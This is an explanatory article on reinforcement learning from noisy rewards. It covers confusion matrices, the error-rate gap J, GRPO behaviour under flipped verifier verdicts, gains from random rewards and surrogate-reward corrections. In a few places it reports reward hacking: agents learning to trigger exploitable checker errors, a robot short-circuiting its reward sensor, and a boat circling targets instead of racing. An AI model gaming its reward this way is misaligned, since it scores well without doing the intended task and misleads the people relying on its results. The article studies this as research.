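# Reinforcement learning from randomly perturbed rewards: estimating and correcting reward noise

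## True rewards, observed rewards and the random-noise model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and large language models. The program often receives a faulty version of the intended reward because a sensor misreads or an automatic checker rejects a correct answer. One family of methods treats these faults as random noise. These methods estimate how often each true reward turns into each wrong one, then replace the observed rewards with corrected values that equal the true rewards on average. Researchers first tested them in 2018 on arcade games and simulated control tasks, and have since applied them to language models. How well they work depends heavily on whether the faults are random.

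### Agents, policies and returns

The agent is the learning program. At each step it is in some state s (a board position, a camera image), takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state. Its policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onward, usually with later rewards counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The agent's task is to find a policy with a high expected return. When the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, the setting is a Markov decision process, or MDP. Murphy's book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents most of the field's algorithms as ways to find a good policy in an MDP whose workings the agent does not know beforehand.

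Q-learning does this by estimating values. It keeps a number Q(s, a) for each state and action: the return the agent can expect if it takes a in s and acts as well as possible from then on. After each step it moves that number a little towards what has just happened:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the new state, α is the step size, and the maximum runs over the actions b available in s′. The reward appears only once in the formula, but an error in it can distort the value estimates of states many steps earlier, because the value of s′ feeds into the value of s, which feeds into the values of the states that lead to s.

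Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, typically a neural network with parameters θ. The simplest, REINFORCE, plays out an episode, measures the return G that followed each action and shifts θ in proportion to G · ∇ log π(a|s), which makes actions with high returns more probable. This shift points in the right direction on average but varies a great deal between episodes. Murphy shows that subtracting a baseline from G (any number that does not depend on the action) leaves the average direction unchanged and can reduce the variation. A common baseline is the policy's expected return from that state. The difference estimates the action's advantage, which is how much better it did than the policy usually does from that state.

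### True reward and observed reward

All of this assumes that r is the reward the designers intended. Here r* denotes that true reward, which the agent never sees, and r̃ denotes the observed reward it learns from. The two can differ for ordinary reasons. Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, give the example of a robot whose sensors respond to temperature and lighting, so the same good movement earns different readings on different days. They also note that human instructors can give drastically different feedback on the same behaviour. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give an example that recurs in many forms, in which an automatic checker that compares strings of characters may accept "1/2" but reject the equal answer "0.5".

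What counts as an error depends on what the designers want. Suppose a language model reaches the correct answer to a sum by two mistakes that cancel. Then r* is 1 if only the final answer matters, but 0 if the reasoning must also be sound. In the second case, a checker that rewards the answer has made an error, as Gupta and Joshi note. Every error rate therefore depends on the choice of r*.

### The confusion matrix, the error rates and J

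Wang and colleagues describe the noise with a table, the confusion matrix C. The entry in row j and column k is the probability that the agent observes reward level k when the true level is j. With only two levels, 0 and 1, two numbers fix the whole table. The false-positive rate ρ⁺ is the probability that a true 0 appears as 1, and the false-negative rate ρ⁻ is the probability that a true 1 appears as 0. Take ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2:

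| | Observed 0 | Observed 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| True 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Each row sums to 1. A wrong answer earns 0.1 on average and a correct one 0.8, so the gap between them, which was 1 in true rewards, has shrunk to 0.7. That gap is J:

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ = 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7

It also equals the determinant of the table, 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.7, and statisticians know it as Youden's index, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. The average observed reward follows from it directly:

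E[r̃ | r*] = ρ⁺ + J · r*

Suppose an agent answers 100 questions and gets 30 right. On average, the checker rewards 24 of the 30 correct answers and 7 of the 70 wrong ones. The observed success rate is 31%, close to the true 30%, even though nearly a quarter of the rewards went to wrong answers. If the agent later gets 90 right, the observed rate is 73%. The true improvement is 60 points, but the observed improvement is only 42, which is 60 multiplied by J = 0.7. At J = 1, the observed reward is exact. At J = 0, the two rows of the table are identical and the observed reward carries no information about the true one. When J is negative, wrong answers receive more reward on average than correct ones.

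Papers on noisy rewards differ in what their plus and minus signs mean. In Wang and colleagues' notation, the subscript marks the true reward, so e₊, the probability that a truly high reward appears as a low one, is the false-negative rate, and e₋ is the false-positive rate. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) use the sign to mark the mistaken verdict, so ρ⁺ is the false-positive rate. Matching plus signs when carrying a formula from one paper to the other therefore swaps the two error rates. This mistake is easy to miss because J is symmetric in them and doesn't change. From here on, ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ have El Mansouri and colleagues' meaning.

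Rewards with more than two levels need a larger table. In the Atari games that Wang and colleagues used, the rewards are −1, 0 and 1, so the table has three rows and three columns. For a pendulum-balancing task with continuous rewards, they divided the range into 17 intervals and treated each as a level. Finer intervals approximate the reward more closely, but the table then has more entries to estimate.

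### Bias and variance

Noise can harm an estimate by adding variance or bias. Variance scatters single observations on both sides of the true value, sometimes far from it, but its effect on their average shrinks as observations accumulate. Bias shifts the average itself, and more observations do not remove it.

Noise with a mean of zero is the easy case because it adds only variance. If a sensor reads one unit too high as often as one unit too low, the average of 100 independent readings is typically within about a tenth of a unit of the true value. An algorithm that takes small steps does much of this averaging automatically, but learning is slower and sometimes less stable.

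Errors in a two-valued reward cannot be unbiased in this way. A true 1 can only be observed as 1 or 0, so any false negatives pull its average below 1, and any false positives push the average of a true 0 above 0. In the example above, the rewards for a million repetitions of a wrong answer would still average about 0.1. Earlier work on noisy rewards had assumed unbiased noise, so Wang and colleagues modelled the errors with a confusion matrix, which does not require that assumption. They replace each observed reward with a surrogate reward, chosen so that the average equals the true reward. This removes the bias but increases the variance.

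### Random noise and systematic error

A matrix of probabilities suggests that the reward may be randomly changed after every action. This model fits if an agent that repeats the same action in the same situation gets a new random error each time, rather than the same error.

An error is random noise if it is drawn afresh each time, with probabilities that depend only on the true reward, as when a loose connection drops one sensor reading in ten. An error that recurs is systematic, and depends on the state, the action or the output itself. The string-matching checker, for example, rejects "0.5" every time. Human raters produce both kinds. A tired rater who marks the same essay differently on two afternoons adds something close to random noise, while one who always prefers the longer essay makes a systematic error.

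*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) states the distinction formally for language models. Random noise is independent of the question and the answer once the true reward is fixed, while systematic error is a function of both. Under random noise, ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ stay constant whatever the agent learns, but under systematic error they can change during training as the agent's answers change. For example, a checker might accept every answer containing a certain word. If one wrong answer in a hundred contains the word at the start of training, a measurement gives ρ⁺ = 0.01. If the agent comes to use the word in every answer, ρ⁺ rises to 1, although the checker has not changed. An error like this, which gives too much reward and which the agent can learn to trigger, is called an exploitable error.

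In an intermediate case, El Mansouri and colleagues let ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ differ between questions but draw each error independently within a question. Repeating an answer still gives a new draw, so the noise within each question is random in the sense used here. But a single confusion matrix for the whole data set would average over questions with quite different error rates.

### Verifiers and the group-relative advantage

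Language-model training fits easily into the MDP framework. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) define the state as the question plus the text written so far, and the action as the next token (a word or a piece of one). The new state is the old one with that token added. In reasoning tasks, the reward typically comes only at the end, for the answer as a whole.

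A verifier supplies that reward. *Tülu 3* (2024), a training recipe for open language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for a method that keeps the objective of learning from human feedback but replaces the learned model of human preferences with a verification function. In the mathematics training that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, where a simple rule could find and check it. The developers avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen reward hacking with such models, meaning that the trained model finds ways to score well without doing the task. Gupta and Joshi sort verifiers into programs that compare an answer with a reference, programs that run the output (as when unit tests run submitted code), and language models that act as judges.

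In their survey, a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and accepted no wrong ones, which makes J about 0.90. A language-model verifier on the same benchmark had a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2%, so J was about 0.50. These figures are averages over many answers, so they don't show whether the errors are random. By the repetition test, all of the rule-based checker's errors are systematic, because a deterministic program gives the same verdict on the same text every time. Treating them as noise assumes that they occur as if at random across the variety of answers a model writes. That may be a fair approximation, but training can invalidate it.

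The usual way to turn verdicts into learning is to compare answers to the same question. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples a group of G answers (64 in that work) and uses their average reward as the baseline. This saves training a second network, often as large as the first, to predict returns. The advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

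where std is the standard deviation within the group. Liu and colleagues argued that the division distorts learning: questions that are nearly always right or nearly always wrong have a small standard deviation, so dividing by it gives them extra weight. Their variant, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), leaves it out, together with a division by answer length:

A_i = r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)

If two of eight answers to a question are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Dr. GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, while GRPO gives them 1.73 and −0.58. If the verifier also passes one wrong answer by mistake, the mean rises to 0.375. Dr. GRPO then gives that answer an advantage of 0.625, the same as the two correct answers, whose advantage has dropped from 0.75. A single error therefore changes the advantage of every answer in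 the group. If all eight answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

### How the subject developed

Early work on noisy rewards focused mostly on variance. Pendrith and Ryan warned in their 1997 technical report, *Estimator Variance in Reinforcement Learning*, that excessive variance in Q-value estimates can make learning unstable or even impossible. Strens (2000) and Moreno and colleagues (2006) also studied noisy rewards. Wang and colleagues list all three among works that depend on unbiased noise.

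Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) dropped that assumption in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They added a state-dependent corruption function to the MDP, so the agent might observe the maximum reward in a particular state whatever the true reward there. The errors in their examples are systematic. A house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, and a boat-racing agent circles a lagoon hitting the same targets while it loses every race. They also proved that no agent can be sure of doing well without some assumption about the corruption.

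Two papers first posted in 2018 studied easier versions of the problem. Romoff and colleagues trained a model to predict rewards and the agent to learn from those predictions, which reduces variance when the noise has zero mean. Wang, Liu and Li allowed biased noise but required it to follow a confusion matrix, and borrowed their correction from research on classifiers trained with wrong labels.

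Researchers returned to the question once verifiers had become a standard source of reward for language models. In 2025 El Mansouri and colleagues, among others, applied error-rate corrections to group-relative training. In 2026 researchers also began studying non-random errors. Egashira and colleagues planted systematic errors in an arithmetic checker and observed how these affected training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined persistent false positives from a test suite already in use.

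## What uncorrected random noise does to learning

An agent that learns directly from noisy rewards often finds the right policy anyway. For rewards of 0 and 1, this follows from the formula for the average observed reward:

E[r̃ | r*] = ρ⁺ + J · r*

Suppose that every episode lasts T steps. Expected values add up even when the errors at different steps are correlated, so a policy with true return G* has the expected observed return

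E[G̃] = J · E[G*] + ρ⁺ · (1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1))

The last term is the same for every policy, so the noise multiplies each policy's true return by J and adds the same amount to all of them. As long as J is above 0, the ranking of the policies does not change. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2025) gives the general rule that noise does not change the best policy if, on average, it multiplies the reward by a positive number and adds a constant.

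With ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2 again, and ten undiscounted steps, true returns of 6 and 4 become 5.2 and 3.8 on average. The better policy still has the higher average return, but the gap shrinks from 2 to 1.4. Similarly, if one policy answers 30% of questions correctly and another 50%, the observed rates are 31% and 45%. Single rewards vary about as much as before, so with this smaller gap, telling the two policies apart with the same confidence takes about twice as many answers.

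In group-relative training, subtracting the group's average removes the shift ρ⁺ from every reward and leaves the clean signal multiplied by J. Gupta and Joshi add that this is exact only if the algorithm stops after the subtraction. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which introduces another factor that also depends on the noise.

### When the ranking changes

The argument holds only if J is positive, all episodes have the same length and there are only two reward levels. If any of these conditions fails, the wrong policy can look best.

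If J is negative, the formula multiplies every return by a negative number, which reverses the ranking of policies. For example, a checker with ρ⁺ = 0.6 and ρ⁻ = 0.5 gives an average reward of 0.6 for a wrong answer and 0.5 for a right one. The policy with the highest expected reward therefore always answers incorrectly, and more training brings the agent closer to that policy.

Episode length matters when the agent can influence it. In a standard balancing task, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. It receives a reward of +1 for every step, and the episode ends when the pole falls. Suppose noise turns the +1 into −1 with probability 0.7. The average reward per step is then 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4. Balancing for 200 steps gives an average total of −80, while dropping the pole after ten steps gives −4, so ending early looks best.

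This can happen even when J is positive. A true −1 never occurs in the task, so the false-positive rate does not affect the observed rewards. If that rate is 0, J is 0.3 and the average observed reward is 0.3 · r* − 0.7. The −0.7 is a penalty on every step, which the agent can avoid by ending the episode. A positive shift has the opposite effect. In a maze that gives a reward of 1 at the exit and 0 elsewhere, a false-positive rate of 0.1 gives the agent an average reward of 0.1 for each step of wandering, so more than ten such steps yield more than the exit does. Language models that receive one reward per answer do not have this problem, because the shift is the same for long and short answers.

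With more than two reward levels, the average observed reward may no longer be a linear function of the true reward. Suppose the true rewards are 0, 1 and 1.5, and noise turns 1.5 into 0 in 40% of cases but leaves the other two unchanged. The reward of 1.5 then averages 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, so an agent choosing between it and the reward of 1 picks the wrong one. Chen and colleagues designed their method partly for confusion matrices of this kind, which can change the best policy.

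Noise can change the ranking of policies even when it preserves the order of the average rewards. Suppose the noise replaces a reward of 1.5 with 0 only 20% of the time, so that its observed average is 1.2. One policy always earns 1, and another earns 1.5 three times out of four and 0 otherwise. The second policy has a higher average true reward (1.125 against 1) but a lower average observed reward (0.9 against 1). To preserve the ranking of all policies of equal length, the average observed reward must increase linearly with the true reward, which is always the case with two reward levels and a positive J.

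### Learning speed and the boundary at J = 0

Even with a correct ranking, a training algorithm may not reach the best policy. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) therefore models how GRPO learns under noise. It treats each question as a choice among a few recurring ways of answering, some right and some wrong, and tracks p, the total probability of the wrong ones. The observed reward has mean q = ρ⁺ + J(1 − p) and standard deviation σ = √(q(1 − q)). After GRPO's normalisation, the average advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ.

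An update changes the log-odds of a wrong answer in proportion to this gap and to p(1 − p). Converting the change in log-odds into a change in p brings in p(1 − p) a second time. With step size η, the result is

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Everything after the minus sign is positive except possibly J, so the sign of J determines whether p falls or rises. If J is positive, p falls towards 0 and the model improves, while a negative J pushes p towards 1. At J = 0, p drifts randomly with no average movement. With a positive J, noise changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up, which Rad and colleagues call "rate, not fate". They estimate that training at J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as with clean rewards. Learning is also slow when p is close to 0 or 1, and it never starts if the model gives no right answers, because there is nothing to reinforce.

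The researchers tested the model by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model from Alibaba, on about 10,000 Python programming problems. Unit tests supplied the true verdict on each program, and the researchers flipped verdicts independently at random. They ran each setting five times, sampling eight programs per problem and training for 1,410 steps, or two passes through the data. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B solved about 12.8% of the 594 held-out problems on the first attempt.

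| J | ρ⁺ | ρ⁻ | Held-out problems solved | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The regime changes where the equation predicts, but the fall at J = −0.1 is surprisingly steep for such a small negative value. Rad and colleagues suspect that the failing model wrote longer programs, which the software cut off and scored 0. This would add false negatives and lower J further.

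The evidence that runs with noisy rewards eventually reach the same accuracy as runs without noise is weaker. The noisy runs were still improving when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues leave open what accuracy they would have reached. When the amount of training is fixed, slower learning leads to lower accuracy.

The two runs at J = 0.3 also differ, although the simple scaling argument predicts the same result for both. False positives do more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to the final stage of learning, where their equation makes the remaining error shrink as 1/t² without false negatives and as 1/t with them. But those rates would favor the run with only false positives, which did worse.

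The σ in the same equation is a better explanation. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, σ is 0.19 with only false negatives and 0.44 with only false positives. J/σ is then 1.56 in the first case and 0.68 in the second, so learning starts more than twice as fast with false negatives. A group of eight programs with one right answer shows why. With ρ⁻ = 0.7, the right program usually gets no reward and the model learns nothing from the group. When the right program does get a reward, it is the only one that does, so it gets a large advantage of 2.6. With ρ⁺ = 0.7, the verifier always rewards the right program but also rewards about five of the seven wrong ones, and all six get an advantage of 0.58.

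By the same formula, false negatives should slow learning more than false positives once the model answers correctly more than half the time. Rad and colleagues' runs stayed far below that accuracy, so their finding may apply only to problems that are hard for the model.

### Flipping whole groups or single answers

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, had already found that training on mathematics can tolerate a lot of reward noise. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 problems with PPO, an algorithm that uses a second network to predict returns instead of comparing answers within a group. They flipped the rewards of all answers to a random share of the questions, so right answers earned 0 and wrong ones 1. With 40% of questions flipped (J = 0.2), accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% under clean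 rewards. With 50% flipped (J = 0), training collapsed.

The low starting point makes this rise look more impressive than it is. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured 41.6% for the same untrained model with a different prompt. Much of the rise from 5% may therefore have come from the model learning to format its answers so that the checker could read them.

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B tolerated much less noise. Lv and colleagues report that its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 0 when they flipped the rewards for 30% of questions, even though Rad and colleagues' equation predicts slow improvement at that noise level (J = 0.4). Lv and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's weak reasoning, and it also did worse than Qwen with clean rewards. The equation describes average movement in small steps, so it doesn't account for a series of bad updates ruining a model before the average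 can take effect, though nobody has shown that this happened to Llama.

Lv and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on open-ended questions, with rewards from learned models of human preference. In head-to-head comparisons, training with an 85%-accurate reward model gave a net advantage of only 4 percentage points over training with a 75%-accurate one, but 25 points over training with a 65%-accurate one. The reward models' errors were not random flips, and the least accurate model's scores were also bunched around the middle, so accuracy alone may not explain the larger gap.

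In the mathematics experiments, Lv and colleagues flipped whole questions because they expected flips of single answers to slow learning without much effect on the final result. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found evidence to the contrary in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained two models on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with three unit tests each. The reward was the share of tests that a program passed, and each group contained 16 programs. Each test result had a 10% chance of being inverted, so J was 0.8 in every setting. The settings differed only in which results flipped together. The table gives the best reward on held-out problems, as measured by the correct tests.

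| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results in a group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test, for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests of one program | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Each result separately | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Flips shared by the group lowered scores by at most 1.4 points, while flips within the group lowered them by 3.0 to 4.6. The sizes of these drops are uncertain because many of the settings had only one or two runs, but the pattern appeared in both models.

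The difference comes from the group-relative advantage. The ranking argument cannot explain it, because the average observed reward is the same in all four noisy settings. When the noise inverts a whole group, every reward r becomes 1 − r, so every advantage keeps its size but changes sign. With a flip probability of p, the average advantage is 1 − 2p times the clean one. The model takes some steps in exactly the wrong direction but more in the right one.

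Flipping the rewards of single programs changes the order within the group and can create differences where none exist. If all 16 programs are correct, their clean rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from them, even if the whole group is inverted. But if noise flips the reward of one program, GRPO gives that program an advantage of −3.9 although it is as good as the others. At a 10% flip rate, false differences appear in about four out of five all-correct groups. All-correct groups become more common as the model improves, which may partly explain why single flips do more damage than inverting whole groups.

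Plesner and colleagues then varied the rate of whole-group flips, with three to six runs of Qwen3 8B at each rate. Averaged over two late checkpoints, the reward stayed within 1 point of clean training up to a rate of 20%, and was 2.0 points lower at 30%. Larger losses are possible, because the 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and every measurement uses the same 90 problems.

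At 40% noise, the best reward was 8.3 points lower. The model solved 75.6% of problems on the first attempt, against 81.4% for the clean model, but solved as many within 16 attempts. Even at 50%, the reward rose from 0.487 before training to 0.599. The model could still learn the format, because the noise never altered the 0.25 penalty for a response without a proper code block.

Another 25 runs combined different false-positive and false-negative rates, but their design makes it impossible to tell whether false positives harm learning more than false negatives. For each group, the software made one random decision to turn all passes into fails, with probability ρ⁻, and another to turn all fails into passes, with probability ρ⁺. If only one of these happens, all rewards in the group are equal and every advantage is zero. If both happen, every advantage changes sign. Swapping ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ therefore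 leaves the probability of each outcome unchanged. Plesner and colleagues point this out themselves and show that the format penalty does not solve the problem. The runs are thus not evidence for or against Rad and colleagues' finding.

Real judges can do more damage than one would expect from the random flips. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted the test results. The best reward was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the reward peaked at 0.704 early in training and then declined, while the scores the judge gave kept rising.

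### Gains from random rewards

At J = 0, all policies earn the same average reward, so the agent can learn nothing from it. Shao and colleagues nevertheless improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, by giving each answer a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, whatever the answer contained. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%, compared with a rise of 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Accuracy also improved with probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001, but not with 0, where all rewards are equal.

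Rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label raised scores by 24.1 points. However, labels assumed to be wrong can be right, and Gupta and Joshi report that 16.4% of those in Zhu and Kang's data were. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from random rewards or got worse. Researchers have proposed three explanations for the gains.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of answers. To keep the policy from moving too far, it ignores further pushes on a token's probability once that probability has moved in the same direction by more than a set proportion, often 20%. Random rewards push the probability up as often as down. If a token starts at 0.9, clipping stops the downward pushes once it falls below 0.72, but never stops the upward ones, because a probability of 0.9 cannot rise by 20%. On balance,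 likely tokens become more likely, and the model does more of what it already tended to do.

One such habit was useful in this model. Before training, 65% of its answers included Python code, along with output the model made up without running the code. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

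Two experiments support this account. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the reliable gain disappeared, and accuracy rose or fell by chance from run to run. Making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points without any training. But clipping helps only if the model has a useful habit to amplify. Rad and colleagues' run at J = 0 also used clipping but gained only 0.6 points.

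A second explanation is that Qwen's training data may have included the test questions, and random rewards may lead the model to retrieve memorized answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes this mechanism, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the results to contaminated data. Experiments in the 2025 paper reproduced the contrast between Qwen and Llama, and showed only marginal gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a version already trained to follow instructions.

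*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers a third explanation, in which clipping mainly changes entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Concentrating that probability can help if the model's preferred answers are good, but it can also fix the model on a poor solution. The same paper disputes the contamination explanation because the data used for its reinforcement learning do not appear among the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math's training data. This rebuttal is limited because the list may be incomplete, and test questions could have leaked even if the training questions did not.

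Newer experiments weaken explanations that apply only to Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens instead of questions. The model's final accuracy depended strongly on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The strings contained no problems to remember, so the instruction seems to have prompted behaviour that random updates could strengthen. Memorised answers may still have contributed to other models' test scores.

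Some of the reported gain may reflect a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat what a better prompt achieves without training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* concludes that the prompt format probably lowered Qwen's starting accuracy. Shao and colleagues themselves found that even irrelevant filler text in the prompt could raise that accuracy considerably.

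All these explanations attribute the improvement to something other than the reward. They are also a reason for caution about claims of noise tolerance, since a model might improve at J = 0.2 for reasons unrelated to the remaining signal. A run at J = 0 checks for this. Rad et al., Lv et al. and Plesner et al. all included one, and none found a large gain apart from the format learning in Plesner et al.'s runs.

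### What remains for a correction to do

In the three exceptions, surrogate rewards can restore the original ranking of the policies. A step of balancing again averages +1 instead of −0.4, and the reward of 1.5, which averaged 0.9 under noise, again averages more than 1. When J is negative, right answers again earn more on average than wrong ones.

With two reward levels, a positive J and episodes of fixed length, the order is already right. A correction then restores only the scale of the returns, which has much the same effect as taking larger steps and may speed up learning. The scale affects the final result mainly when the training objective includes another term, such as a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. With that penalty, noise lowers the final accuracy.

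## Unbiased surrogate rewards from a known confusion matrix

Wang and colleagues adapted their surrogate rewards from a method for training classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort new ones. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) developed the method in *Learning with Noisy Labels* for two-class problems in which some training labels flip at random, at a rate that depends only on the true class. These rates must be known in advance.

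### From noisy labels to noisy rewards

A classifier learns by reducing its loss, which measures how badly a prediction fits the label, so a wrong label produces a wrong loss. Natarajan and colleagues replace each loss with a weighted difference between the loss for the observed label and the loss for the opposite label. With ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2, the corrected loss for an example labeled positive is 1.286 times the loss for "positive" minus 0.286 times the loss for "negative". For an example labeled negative, the weights are 1.143 for "negative" and 0.143 for "positive". Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss under the true label, whatever the classifier predicts.

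In one test, the researchers took an artificial data set whose classes could be separated by a straight line and flipped 40% of the labels in each class (J = 0.2). The trained classifier still classified 98.5% of the points correctly.

Rewards are simpler than losses because they do not depend on a prediction, so two new numbers are enough. Let r̂₁ be the surrogate for an observed 1 and r̂₀ the surrogate for an observed 0. A true 1 appears as 1 with probability 1 − ρ⁻ and as 0 with probability ρ⁻, and its surrogates should average 1. Those of a true 0 should average 0. This gives two equations in two unknowns:

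(1 − ρ⁻) · r̂₁ + ρ⁻ · r̂₀ = 1

ρ⁺ · r̂₁ + (1 − ρ⁺) · r̂₀ = 0

Subtracting the lower equation from the upper one gives J · (r̂₁ − r̂₀) = 1, so the two surrogates lie 1/J apart. Putting this into the lower equation gives

r̂₁ = (1 − ρ⁺) / J and r̂₀ = −ρ⁺ / J

With ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2, an observed reward of 1 is replaced by 0.9/0.7 = 1.286 and an observed 0 by −0.1/0.7 = −0.143. The surrogate reward averages 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0 for a wrong one. In the earlier example of 100 answers, where 30 were correct and 31 were rewarded, the surrogate rewards add up to 31 × 1.286 − 69 × 0.143 = 30.

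The correction makes the rewards right on average, without identifying which verdicts are wrong. A wrong answer that the checker accepts earns 1.286, more than it did before the correction. But for each such answer, the checker rejects nine other wrong answers on average, and each of those receives −0.143, so the average reward for a wrong answer is zero.

Both surrogates follow from one formula, r̂ = (r̃ − ρ⁺)/J, which inverts the formula for the average observed reward. It also works when J is negative. For the checker with ρ⁺ = 0.6 and ρ⁻ = 0.5, J = −0.1, so an observed 1 counts as −4 and an observed 0 as 6. Right answers still average 1 and wrong ones 0. Natarajan and colleagues assume that the two error rates add up to less than 1, but Wang and colleagues require only that J is not 0.

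For other reward values, only the right-hand sides of the equations change. In the pole-balancing task, the rewards were +1 and −1, and noise turned +1 into −1 with probability 0.7. An observed +1 then counts as 5.67 and an observed −1 stays at −1, so each step averages 0.3 × 5.67 − 0.7 × 1 = 1.

### More than two reward levels

With M reward levels, there are M equations in M unknowns. Let R be the column of true reward levels and R̂ the column of surrogates. The average surrogate for level j is row j of the confusion matrix C multiplied by R̂. These averages should equal the true levels:

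C · R̂ = R, and therefore R̂ = C⁻¹ · R

*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) uses the same inverse to correct the losses of multi-class classifiers. This is called backward correction because it goes one step back through the noise.

In the following example, the true levels are 0, 1 and 2, and noise often turns a 2 into a 0.

| True level | Observed 0 | Observed 1 | Observed 2 | Average observed reward | Average surrogate |
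|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 |

Without correction, an action that truly earns 1 looks better than one that earns 2. Inverting the matrix gives surrogate rewards of −0.857 for an observed 0, 0.571 for an observed 1 and 6.286 for an observed 2. The action that earns 2 then averages 0.6 × (−0.857) + 0.4 × 6.286 = 2, so it correctly ranks above the action that earns 1. The surrogate for an observed 2 is so high because it offsets the 60% of cases in which a true 2 is observed as 0.

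The inverse exists only if no row of C is a weighted combination of the others. Suppose a sensor always reports the lowest and highest levels correctly but reports the middle level as one or the other with equal probability. The middle row is then the average of the other two, so the middle level's average surrogate must lie halfway between those of the lowest and highest levels. This is correct if the true levels are 0, 1 and 2, but if they are 0, 1 and 5, no choice of surrogates is unbiased for all three levels, because surrogates that average 0 and 5 for the lowest and highest levels average 2.5 for the middle level instead of 1.

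Dividing continuous rewards into intervals adds a rounding error, because every reward in an interval is replaced by a single value, such as the midpoint. Wang and colleagues divided the rewards in their pendulum task into 17 intervals of width 1 and used the top of each interval as its value, so rounding could change a reward by almost 1. Halving the width would halve this maximum error, but the matrix would grow from 17 rows to 34. Since each row sums to 1, the number of probabilities to find would rise from 17 × 16 = 272 to 34 × 33 = 1,122.

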